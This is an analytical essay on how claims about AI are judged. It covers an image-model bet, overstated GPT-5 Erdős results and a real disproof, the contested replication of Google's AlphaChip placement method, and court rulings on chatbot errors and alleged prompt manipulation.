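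Imagen's three passes depended on looser judgments. Google didn't let Imagen draw people, so Alexander replaced the people in the prompts with robots. The robot in the cathedral didn't look much like a farmer, but he accepted it because it had "a little hat" and because asking for a robot had complicated the prompt. In the same post he failed DALL-E 2 for putting its farmer in front of the cathedral instead of inside it, and said he was being "unkind". The terms required every detail to be right, so he should have judged Imagen just as strictly.

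Edwin Chen's data-labeling company, Surge AI, asked ten of its raters to judge each picture. Nine accepted the best cat picture. The raters split evenly over the llama, because some thought the bell looked like a globe. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. In a separate blind comparison, raters slightly preferred DALL-E 2's robot farmers to Imagen's.

The bet gave Surge AI's raters no authority, but Alexander accepted their verdict. *Edwin Chen*, a page in an online archive of his blog, preserves the retraction, in which he apologized to Vitor and said he would add the claim to his list of mistakes. The later rounds went as follows:

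| Pictures | Model | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI's raters | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen and his team | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 |

Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), a page on a forecasting site, shows a community forecast of 90% that a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023, but none did. Some people who had bet on the same question elsewhere were outraged at Chen, although the images still didn't show a bell on the llama's tail.

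GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. This is much stronger evidence than the bet required, since a model with a 10% success rate would do this only about once in 100,000 attempts. Gwern ruled that Alexander had clearly won. He counted the basketball as red, allowing for a yellow tint over the whole picture, but its color didn't affect the result because Alexander needed only three passes and had four without it.

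Vitor conceded, but complained about how Alexander had behaved. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander agreed that he had changed the terms, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting Vitor. In his victory post he had written that "we agreed that robots could stand in for humans", but in 2022 he had described the robots as "not-in-the-original-bet".

The phrase "in every particular" caused trouble because it left open how red a red ball had to be, and so did the lack of any rule about substitutions. The date, the prompts, the number of images and the pass mark caused none. Alexander and Vitor could have turned each prompt into a checklist (is there a bell, and is it attached to the tail?) and required both of them to approve any change. They could also have given the pictures to raters who didn't know which answers would help which bettor.

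### What the bet didn't settle

In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander says he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", though the bet's terms required much less. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won but objected to the word "master". Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. He also suspected that the bet's five prompts were in the training data, since they had been public for three years.

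Training on those prompts is unlikely to be the main explanation. Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty, and Marcus had found one such prompt himself, in which a nightclub scientist had to hold a blue frisbee and balance a red basketball on it. They also disagreed less about the pictures than their tone suggests. Alexander had ended his own post with a more complicated scene, involving a fox, a newspaper and a raven with a key, that GPT-4o got wrong. Both had found that it could combine a few elements but made mistakes with more, and neither had said how many it would have to combine to count as mastery.

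### Ten problems listed as open

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and offered cash prizes for many of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that lists more than 1,200 of them and marks each as open or solved.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the October 2025 claim grew. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, all of them open for decades. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to TechCrunch (2025), he explained that "open" on his site means only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted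 his post, and the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck acknowledged that "only solutions in the literature were found".

Bloom held Weil's claim to the standard Weil himself had set by writing "previously unsolved", so he wasn't moving the goalposts. The claim didn't meet that standard. The mistake was in how Weil described GPT-5's answers, and no one showed that the answers themselves were wrong.

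GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding papers that the person who keeps the list had missed. The Decoder points out that such searches are especially useful when the papers are scattered and use different terms. It also reports that the mathematician Terence Tao sees this kind of tedious work as AI's most immediate use in mathematics. The ten papers were therefore good evidence that GPT-5 could help with literature searches, but no evidence that it could prove something new.

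People who were trying to be careful soon made the same mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 on Problem 333. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof and said that "to the best of our knowledge" no human had solved the problem. Within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly. By 4 January he and Price had a solution to Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

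Researchers also began to report the two kinds of success separately. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind announced that its system had helped solve four of 700 problems marked open and had found forgotten solutions to nine more.

### A conjecture that really was open

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a way of scaling the grid that gives roughly n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, and he conjectured that it must do so for any arrangement. The model constructed arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is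 a fixed number above zero. When n is large enough, this is more than Erdős's grid gives. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof before announcing it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version that its nine authors worked through themselves, with comments from each of them. Anyone who wanted to check Weil's claim in October had to ask Bloom what his label meant, but in May he was one of the people vouching for the unit distance proof.

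The problem's importance was also on record before the model solved it. Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof. On 16 April 2026, about a month before OpenAI's announcement, Bloom included the problem in a blog post called "Top 10 Erdős Problems", which he wrote because some people had concluded from AI's earlier successes that all Erdős problems were trivial. Anyone who called the problem trivial after the announcement would have had to explain why it didn't belong on Bloom's list.

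### The AI effect

The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop counting something as intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is the usual example. When computers began to beat the best players, many people decided that chess had only needed fast calculation. Alexander similarly complains that every time someone has named a task that needs "real understanding", AI has managed it with better pattern-matching.

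Some skeptics do behave this way, but a machine can also pass a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* (2022), Marcus compared earlier supposed solutions to compositionality to Clever Hans, a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reacting to small movements that questioners made without noticing. When questioners didn't know the answer, and so couldn't give these cues, Hans usually failed. Pfungst was therefore right to stop counting the taps as arithmetic.

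The mathematicians who praised the unit distance result also found reasons to be less impressed by it. Timothy Gowers at first thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, since he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things until it got lucky. Bloom's surprise also faded a little when he heard that it was a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the right group of experts would have found it too if they had spent as much time looking for a counterexample as they did studying the model's proof.

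Most of this isn't evasive, though it looks like the AI effect. Gowers and Bloom had a reason to value a proof more highly, because it would probably have needed new methods that could be used on other problems. Gowers also wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Wood's belief is harder to check, and she added that nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group. Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried and failed to find a counterexample, warned that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once they have seen it.

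To make such judgments less dependent on hindsight, Gowers suggested measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, with surprising hints counting for more. In this case, the first hint would be "Look for a counterexample". He guessed that the sequence of hints would be shorter than for a celebrated proof about a related problem, but said he was "speculating wildly". To use this as a standard, mathematicians would have to agree on how to score the hints before the next result arrives.

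### Justified and evasive revisions

People who revise a standard after a result should be able to do what Pfungst could: name a defect in the old test, show that it affected the result, accept the revision when it hurts their own side, and say what would meet the new standard.

By this measure, Marcus did fairly well after the image bet. He had argued in 2022 that success on particular prompts wouldn't settle the general question, so he wasn't inventing a new standard in 2025. He also acknowledged the win. His point about training data was weaker, because he named a possible defect without showing that it explained the result. He then predicted that failures would "still be easy to find at the end of 2027", which is a real forecast but a vague one. He had found half a dozen in less than an hour, so he could have made the forecast precise by promising to concede if he couldn't find six in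 an hour that independent raters agreed were failures. The prompts should also be ones that a competent illustrator could draw.

Enthusiasts have to meet the same standard after a failure. Alexander had a good reason to switch to robots in 2022, since Imagen wouldn't draw people. But he also used the switch to excuse the missing farmer, without showing that Imagen could have drawn a farmer otherwise. After Bloom's correction, Bubeck said, correctly, that searching the literature is hard. That was a fair new claim because he had already given up the old one. Offering the ten papers as proof that Weil had been nearly right would have been an evasion.

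The research group Epoch AI tried to settle such arguments in advance. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems that Bloom chose as significant and difficult, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each, with 72 hours and a budget of $300, and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. Epoch AI reported those successes but left Astra's score at 3%, because the extra attempts hadn't followed the rules.

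Epoch AI also acknowledged weaknesses in the benchmark when it published these first results. A model might make a discovery but run out of money while translating it into Lean. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, so it might well have scored zero. Later models may also learn published solutions in training. If that happens, Epoch AI plans to drop the problems that people or machines had solved before a model's training ended and compare all the models on the rest.

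## Google's chip-design method: when a replication fails

In 2021, Google researchers said that an AI method had matched or beaten human experts at laying out parts of a chip. This is Google's best-known claim about AI and chip design, and it was hard to check because outsiders had to rebuild some of the software and use other chips. In their tests, the method did worse than older ones. Google replied that the outsiders hadn't run its method as described.

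### Fitting the pieces onto a chip

A computer chip consists of dozens of blocks. One block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memory, and millions of tiny standard cells, which do the logic. Engineers have to position the macros so that the cells still fit and the wires stay short, because long wires make a chip slower and use more power. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues wrote in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021) that this took people months, and that software took up to 72 hours to evaluate a single layout.

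Google's method used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually learns which actions score well. The program put macros on a grid one at a time. Other software then arranged the standard cells in clusters, and the program received a score for the finished layout. Measuring real speed and power would have taken too long to repeat tens of thousands of times, so the score came from a quick estimate called the proxy cost:

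proxy cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density

Congestion is how crowded the wiring is, density is how tightly the components are packed, and λ and γ set how much each counts. The software estimates the length of a connection by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle around the points that the connection joins. For points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 5), that gives 3 + 4 = 7.

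In a stage called pre-training, Google first trained the program for 48 hours on 20 blocks from its TPUs, the chips it designs for AI. The program then had up to six hours to lay out each of five new blocks. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that its layouts were "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics. Their results support most of this claim. On one measure of timing, the program beat the human layout for all five blocks, but on another it did worse for three.

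They also compared it with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout. It keeps every change that lowers the cost and some that raise it, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre layout. The probability of keeping a change that raises the cost is e^(−increase/t), where t is a "temperature" that falls during the search. If a change raises the cost by 0.001, the method has a 37% chance of keeping it when t is 0.001, but only about a 0.005% chance when t is 0.0001. Google gave simulated annealing three times as long as the new method in its tests, and the wires were still 14.4% longer on average.

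### The first outside test

The 2021 paper offered the code "upon reasonable request", and Google published a version called Circuit Training in January 2022. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, found that two key parts were available only as finished programs whose workings they couldn't inspect. They worked out what these parts did and rewrote them. The team also found that the weights λ and γ were both 0.01 in the paper but 0.5 and 1 in the code. Google engineers advised using 0.5 for both.

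The TPU blocks were secret, so the team used three public designs, Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool, each in two manufacturing processes. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires than Google's method in five of the six tests and a lower proxy cost in four. A commercial program from Cadence produced shorter wires in all six. Human experts did better than Google's method on the two larger designs. Google's method beat simulated annealing on one timing measure in four tests. Simulated annealing had the lower proxy cost on each of 17 older public benchmarks.

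Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, used these results in a broader critique, first in a preprint and then in a journal article. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) argued that Google had compared its method with weak versions of older ones. Google's version of simulated annealing could swap, shift and flip macros, but it improved when other researchers added more kinds of move and a better starting layout. Google had also given RePlAce, an academic layout program, clusters of cells instead of individual cells, which Markov said was the wrong way to use it, but Mirhoseini and colleagues had reported that clustering improved RePlAce's results.

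Markov also objected that the six hours excluded pre-training, that Google had tested only five private blocks, and that it had never released its simulated annealing code. His more basic objection was to the proxy cost. For 15 Ariane layouts with low proxy costs, Cheng and colleagues had found that the proxy cost had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with one timing measure and 0.05 with the other, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. A method could therefore get very good at lowering the proxy cost without making a faster chip.

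Some of this critique relied on an unpublished study by another group at Google and outside colleagues. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) says that Markov co-wrote the study and hadn't disclosed this, and that a Google committee found that the study's data did not support its conclusions. Each side can point to unpublished work inside Google, so the study is of little use to an outsider. The people involved also had interests in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues were defending their own invention, Markov worked for a company that sells chip-design software, and Kahng had helped to create RePlAce.

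### Google's reply

Goldie and colleagues made four main objections to the San Diego test. The researchers had skipped pre-training, which was like judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. They had used 26 processes to collect practice layouts instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. They had stopped training too early on all four designs for which they published training curves. Their chips used 45- and 12-nanometer manufacturing technology, while Google's used technology below 7 nanometers, where wiring can become congested at lower densities.

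The critics answered the first objection by pointing to Google's own instructions. Google had reported results there without pre-training because it couldn't yet share the pre-trained model, and according to Markov, it had also written that pre-training wasn't needed to reproduce the paper's results. Goldie and colleagues replied that the code had always allowed pre-training, since it only means running the method on several examples. But outsiders didn't have the 20 TPU blocks Google had used.

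On the issue of stopping training early, Markov pointed out that the instructions with the code did not tell users to continue until the results stopped improving. According to the 2021 paper, however, training ended after two hours without an improvement of at least 0.5%, or after six hours at most. So the San Diego team had followed the instructions, but Google could still fairly object that the team had not followed the paper.

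Goldie and colleagues had their own complaint about openness. They had asked more than ten times for the exact circuit files behind the 45-nanometer results, which were supposed to show that their work was hard to replicate. They hadn't received the files, so they couldn't repeat the test.

In September 2023 *Nature* warned readers that the paper's performance claims were in question. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by the Google team. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". The addendum gave results for one more private block, which Markov considered far too little to settle anything. A journal can find no reason to correct a paper even when no one outside the company has reproduced its results. The researcher who had introduced the paper in a *Nature* commentary had meanwhile retracted that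 commentary, citing the difficulty of replication and the results so far.

Markov also repeats allegations of fraud from a lawsuit by a former Google employee. Goldie and colleagues quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that the employee admitted having no evidence of fraud. The failed replication doesn't help settle whether there was fraud, because honest results often fail to replicate too.

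### Who decides whether a test was good?

The sociologist Harry Collins described a similar dispute among physicists in his book *Changing Order* (1985). Around 1970, Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing, so either Weber was wrong or their detectors were bad. The physicists couldn't tell which detectors were good without knowing whether a good one would register waves of the kind Weber had reported, which was the question in dispute. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

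If somebody runs Google's chip-design method and gets a poor layout, a defender can say that they ran it badly. But if the only accepted sign of running it well is a layout that beats simulated annealing, no failed replication can count as evidence against the method.

Researchers can try to break the circle by testing their equipment on something nobody disputes. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors to see whether the detectors would register them. Collins thought this didn't fully break the circle, since a real wave might differ from an artificial pulse, but it gave the two sides something else to examine.

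The San Diego team had such a check, in which Google engineers ran the method on the same version of Ariane and got similar training curves. Goldie and colleagues answered that this covered only one simple design without pre-training. A later check used the version of Ariane that Google had published with its code. Cheng and colleagues got a proxy cost of 0.772 without pre-training, compared with 0.787 from Google's reported figures (lower is better). Since they could match Google's published result on Google's own example, it is hard to argue that they didn't know how to run the software.

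No two experiments are identical, so a defender of the original claim can always blame a failed replication on some difference in conditions. In 2020, Brian Nosek and Timothy Errington of the Center for Open Science proposed a definition of replication that makes this problem easier to handle. Under their definition, a study replicates an earlier one if any result it might produce would count as evidence about the earlier claim. The conditions can differ, but people must commit to treating both success and failure as informative.

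By this definition, the 2023 study was a good replication of the claim that Google's published code, used according to its instructions, would beat older methods. It was a weaker replication of the 2021 claim about a pre-trained program on modern TPU blocks. The study tested the method without pre-training, a disadvantage that would have made a win impressive and made the loss less damaging than it looked. The Australian triage study and the Spanish test of the Hanoi puzzle had a similar weakness, because they used different models from the originals.

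### A second test with Google's pre-trained model

In 2024 Google made a better test possible by releasing the pre-trained model. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the release and the method's new name, AlphaChip. The Decoder reports that Google had trained the model on 20 TPU blocks but recommended that users also pre-train on their own blocks.

Cheng and colleagues used it for an updated assessment, which a journal accepted in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review. They increased the number of processes collecting practice layouts from 26 to 256, doubled the length of training and added 7-nanometer designs. They also improved their simulated annealing. Three of the new tests used Google's public 7-nanometer version of Ariane, both as published and enlarged to two and four times its size:

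| | 133 macros | 266 macros | 532 macros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wirelength, AlphaChip with pre-training | 0.94 m | 1.88 m | 3.89 m |
| Wirelength, simulated annealing | 0.80 m | 1.62 m | 3.42 m |
| Wirelength, human layout | 0.93 m | 1.87 m | 3.83 m |
| Wirelength, Cadence's program | 0.75 m | 1.51 m | 3.05 m |
| Hours, AlphaChip | 55 | 86 | 189 |
| Hours, simulated annealing | 11 | 7 | 10 |

AlphaChip produced wires 14% to 17% longer than simulated annealing did, and took 5 to 19 times as long, on much more powerful hardware. Cadence's program took less than five minutes each time. But AlphaChip's wirelength was within 2% of that of the human layouts, so the word "comparable" in the 2021 paper is accurate here, at least for wirelength. It is not accurate for a 7-nanometer version of BlackParrot, where the human layout had 27% less wire.

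Google was right that pre-training matters, at least on some designs. Without it, training failed altogether on the largest version of Ariane. On the 7-nanometer BlackParrot, pre-training reduced AlphaChip's wirelength by 22%, although simulated annealing still used 18% less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip. On a 12-nanometer version of MemPool, pre-trained AlphaChip slightly beat simulated annealing on both proxy cost and wirelength. But in a separate test on three small Ariane designs, AlphaChip reached a good layout about as quickly from scratch as with pre-training. Google researchers had reported in 2022 that starting from scratch took five times as long.

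The new tests also gave evidence that AlphaChip was unreliable. In two runs on the same machine, with the same design and the same starting number for its random choices, it could learn normally in one and fail to improve in the other. An engineer might accept this from a tool that runs in minutes, but when a run takes days, a failure wastes far more time.

One of the critics' own findings also failed to replicate. In 2023 they had found that Google's method produced 7% to 10% less wire when it received starting positions from commercial software. Markov treated this as important help that the 2021 paper had not disclosed. Goldie and colleagues reported that removing the positions made no difference on one of their blocks, and removing them did no harm in the updated assessment either. Cheng and colleagues noted that the earlier result came from an older version of the code, a shorter training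 run and a different design. These differences may well explain the change, but Google had made the same kind of defense, and Cheng and colleagues would need to test which of the three mattered.

The replicators list Google's objections and give the remaining gap for each as "None". That is slightly too generous, since they still used half as many graphics processors and half as many data-collecting processes as Google says it used in 2021. They defend using fewer graphics processors by citing Google's own later advice, and using fewer data-collecting processes by citing diminishing gains in speed. Those are good reasons to expect that more hardware would change little, though the replicators didn't test it.

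### Excuses that make predictions

Blaming the conditions can be good science. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and blamed an unknown planet. They calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, astronomers gave the same explanation and named the missing planet Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

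The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists could justifiably protect a theory in this way, as long as their excuses led to new predictions and some of those proved right. An excuse that only protects the theory is ad hoc. Anyone who says a test failed for lack of pre-training should therefore expect a test with pre-training to succeed, and should give up the excuse if that test fails too.

It also helps to ask whether the original paper stated the condition Google's objection relies on, and whether outsiders can test it. Google can't have invented a condition after the replication failed if the paper had already stated it, and outsiders who can test the condition can find out whether it explains the failure.

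| Google's objection | Did the 2021 paper state the condition? | Could outsiders test it? | What the later test found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Yes, 20 blocks for 48 hours | Only partly until Google released its model in 2024 | It helped on some designs, but AlphaChip still usually lost |
| Too little computing power | Yes, including 16 graphics processors | Yes, at some expense | AlphaChip usually lost with about ten times as many collecting processes |
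| Training stopped early | Yes, with a stopping rule | Yes | AlphaChip usually lost after twice as much training |
| Chips too old | No. Its tests used modern TPU blocks, but it did not limit the method to them | Yes, on public 7-nanometer designs | AlphaChip still used more wire than simulated annealing |
| Commercial software too new | No. It published no comparison with commercial layout programs | Yes, with older versions | The 2019 and 2020 versions did nearly as well |

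The first three objections were legitimate when Google made them. Each rested on a condition in the paper and implied that AlphaChip would do better in a better test. It did do somewhat better, but not by enough to support the claim that it beats simulated annealing. Anyone who repeats those objections now needs to name a remaining difference and say how large its effect should be.

The objection about older chips was weaker. Mirhoseini and colleagues had suggested that their method could also help to place traffic lights and dams, so it's odd to rule out a 45-nanometer chip as too different. Goldie and colleagues gave a specific reason, that the weights for congestion and density might need adjusting for older processes. But the San Diego team had already tested three sets of weights on two of the older benchmarks, and simulated annealing won each time.

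Goldie and colleagues had also suggested that the commercial program might have improved by building on their work. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran versions from 2019 and 2020, which predate the *Nature* paper. On a 7-nanometer Ariane, the 2019 version used about 13% less wire than the average of nine runs of Google's method without pre-training.

### Evidence that stays inside the company

Google's strongest evidence is that it uses the layouts. Goldie and colleagues report that three successive TPU designs used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts, and that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips. They also describe a 2020 comparison on 20 TPU blocks, in which engineers ranked layouts without knowing where they came from. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with ties on the remaining blocks. Software licenses prevent Google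 from publishing the details.

Markov suggests that Google may simply have been using its own product on blocks that don't affect a chip's speed. He gives no evidence for this, and the excuse protects the critics' position just as Google's could protect AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues reply that Google would not risk a project worth billions of dollars to make a research paper look good. That is plausible, and the layouts were evidently good enough to manufacture, but their use doesn't show that simulated annealing would have done worse on the same blocks.

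The public tests can't settle that either. AlphaChip usually does worse than older methods on the designs outsiders can get, and as of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no one else who had published a reproduction of the 2021 claims. The method may still do better on TPU blocks, where Google has years of earlier designs to train it on. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, reports that it asked Google for benchmark results and the company did not supply them. Patrick Madden, a chip-layout researcher at Binghamton University, told the magazine that every company has a "secret sauce" and that public benchmarks exist so that rivals can compare results without revealing it.

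Google could also let a neutral group run simulated annealing and AlphaChip on the five blocks from 2021 under a confidentiality agreement. The two sides would first agree on the computing time, the measures and what each result would mean, and put this in writing, as the opponents in the Linda dispute recommended. If AlphaChip won, the critics would have to accept that the public designs they used did not represent Google's chips well. If it lost, Google could no longer blame AlphaChip's poor results on the critics' choice of chips.

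## Court cases over chatbot statements and user misuse

The argument over AlphaChip stayed open because Google could keep its chip layouts secret. A court, by contrast, can order a company to hand over evidence, and it has to decide who wins even when the evidence is incomplete. It usually decides who is responsible, not how good the technology is. In two cases decided in 2024 and 2025, a chatbot had said something plainly false. The airline that ran one chatbot had to pay, but the company that made the other did not.

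### A refund the airline didn't offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offered reduced fares after a death in the family, and its chatbot said that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

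The dispute went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in Canada, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) lists the airline's defences. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have checked the rule, because the chatbot's message linked to a page with the correct one. It also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, and it relied on its contract terms but never showed the tribunal the relevant ones.

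The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue or misleading, and the company must have made it carelessly. The customer must also have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada's best argument was that the customer could have checked another page of its website instead of relying on the chatbot. This is a little like telling a chatbot user to write a better prompt, since both put the work of avoiding the error on the user. But the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, pointed out that the airline hadn't explained why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another. He took the airline's argument about agents to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission".

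Rivers had little evidence about how careful Air Canada had been. An employee had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words", but the airline did not say what kind of chatbot it was. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. One wrong answer was enough for Moffatt to win, and Rivers made no finding about how often the chatbot gave the wrong rule, so the decision is almost no evidence about how reliable chatbots are.

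Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Two sums in his decision are each wrong by C$10, both to Moffatt's disadvantage, so by his own figures the damages should have been C$670.88. These two mistakes don't show that he is unable to add.

### A false accusation that nobody believed

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT eventually replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the foundation. ChatGPT had invented this accusation, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

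Her first reason was that the output was not defamatory. *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains that under Georgia law the test is whether people could reasonably understand a statement as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Cason asked what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have thought. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, and he had seen OpenAI's warnings about this. AEI, an American think tank, adds that ChatGPT had told him it could not open the link he gave it and had no information about the period when the suit began. ABA Journal reports that he learned within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false and never published it.

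Some of the warnings Riehl received were much more useful than others. A general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't help a reader decide which answers to doubt, but a message that it can't open a particular document is an excellent reason to doubt its summary of that document. The ruling is therefore more convincing as a decision about Riehl than as a rule that a standard disclaimer protects the maker. A user who saw no sign of a problem with the answer and didn't know that chatbots invent things might reasonably have believed the accusation.

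Only the person using a chatbot sees its disclaimer. Walters wasn't using ChatGPT and had no chance to check what it wrote about him. If a user had believed the accusation and repeated it, the warning on the user's screen would not have protected his reputation. The law professor Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if disclaimers are always enough, lawsuits of this kind cannot succeed.

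Cason's second reason was that Walters hadn't shown fault. Walters's lawyers argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew the system would invent things. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistaken output "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability, not negligence. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and evidence that OpenAI had done less, but he had neither.

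Cason regarded Walters as a public figure on this subject, so she also considered the stricter standard of "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is true. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce such errors, and Walters offered no expert to dispute this. Goldman worries that a company as large as OpenAI in effect sets the industry standard that courts will use to judge it. An industry can be careful by its own standards and still sell a product that makes too many mistakes for some uses.

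The third reason was that Walters couldn't recover damages. He admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. He couldn't get punitive damages because he hadn't asked OpenAI for a retraction, as Georgia law required. He also couldn't ask the court to presume damage, partly because that would have required proof of actual malice.

OpenAI won even though the output was false, partly because its product was known to be unreliable and a reader with Riehl's experience had good reason not to believe it. That unreliability helped OpenAI defend itself against a defamation claim, but it would be a weakness in a research tool.

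The facts of the two cases help explain why they were decided differently. Moffatt believed the chatbot and spent money because of it, while Riehl was suspicious and checked. Air Canada's chatbot was also describing the company's own rules, and customers have good reason to think that an airline knows those. ChatGPT was describing someone else's lawsuit, which it had just said it couldn't open.

### Did The New York Times use unfair prompts?

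The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over outputs that matched its articles too closely. Its complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing passages almost word for word.

OpenAI blamed the prompts for its models' copying of New York Times articles. Fortune (2024) reports that the company called the copying a "rare bug" and said the newspaper might have "intentionally manipulated prompts" and chosen its examples from many attempts. In a court filing the next month, it accused the Times of paying someone to "hack" its products. According to TorrentFreak's *OpenAI* (2024), the company believed the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts. It said the prompts were deceptive, broke its terms of use and contained portions of the articles that were reproduced.

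Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) reports the reply of the Times's lawyer, who said that what OpenAI called hacking was "simply using OpenAI's products". In March the newspaper told the court that it had needed only the first few words or sentences of an article to get ChatGPT to continue it, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

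Gwern defended GPT-3 by arguing that one working prompt proves the model has an ability, even if many other prompts fail. By the same reasoning, one prompt that produces a long passage of an article is strong evidence that the model has memorized it. This holds even if it took many attempts, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long passage by luck. Suppose a model had never seen the article but could guess each next word correctly half the time, which is generous. Its chance of getting 100 words in a row right would be 0.5^100, or about 1 in 10^30. Even with 100,000 attempts, the chance of succeeding at least once would be only about 1 in 10^25.

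The wording of the prompt matters more, because if the Times pasted in half of an article, only the words that ChatGPT added are evidence of memorization. The model could also have learned a passage from another website that had copied it. To check OpenAI's objection, an outsider would need every prompt, including the ones that didn't work, and the full responses.

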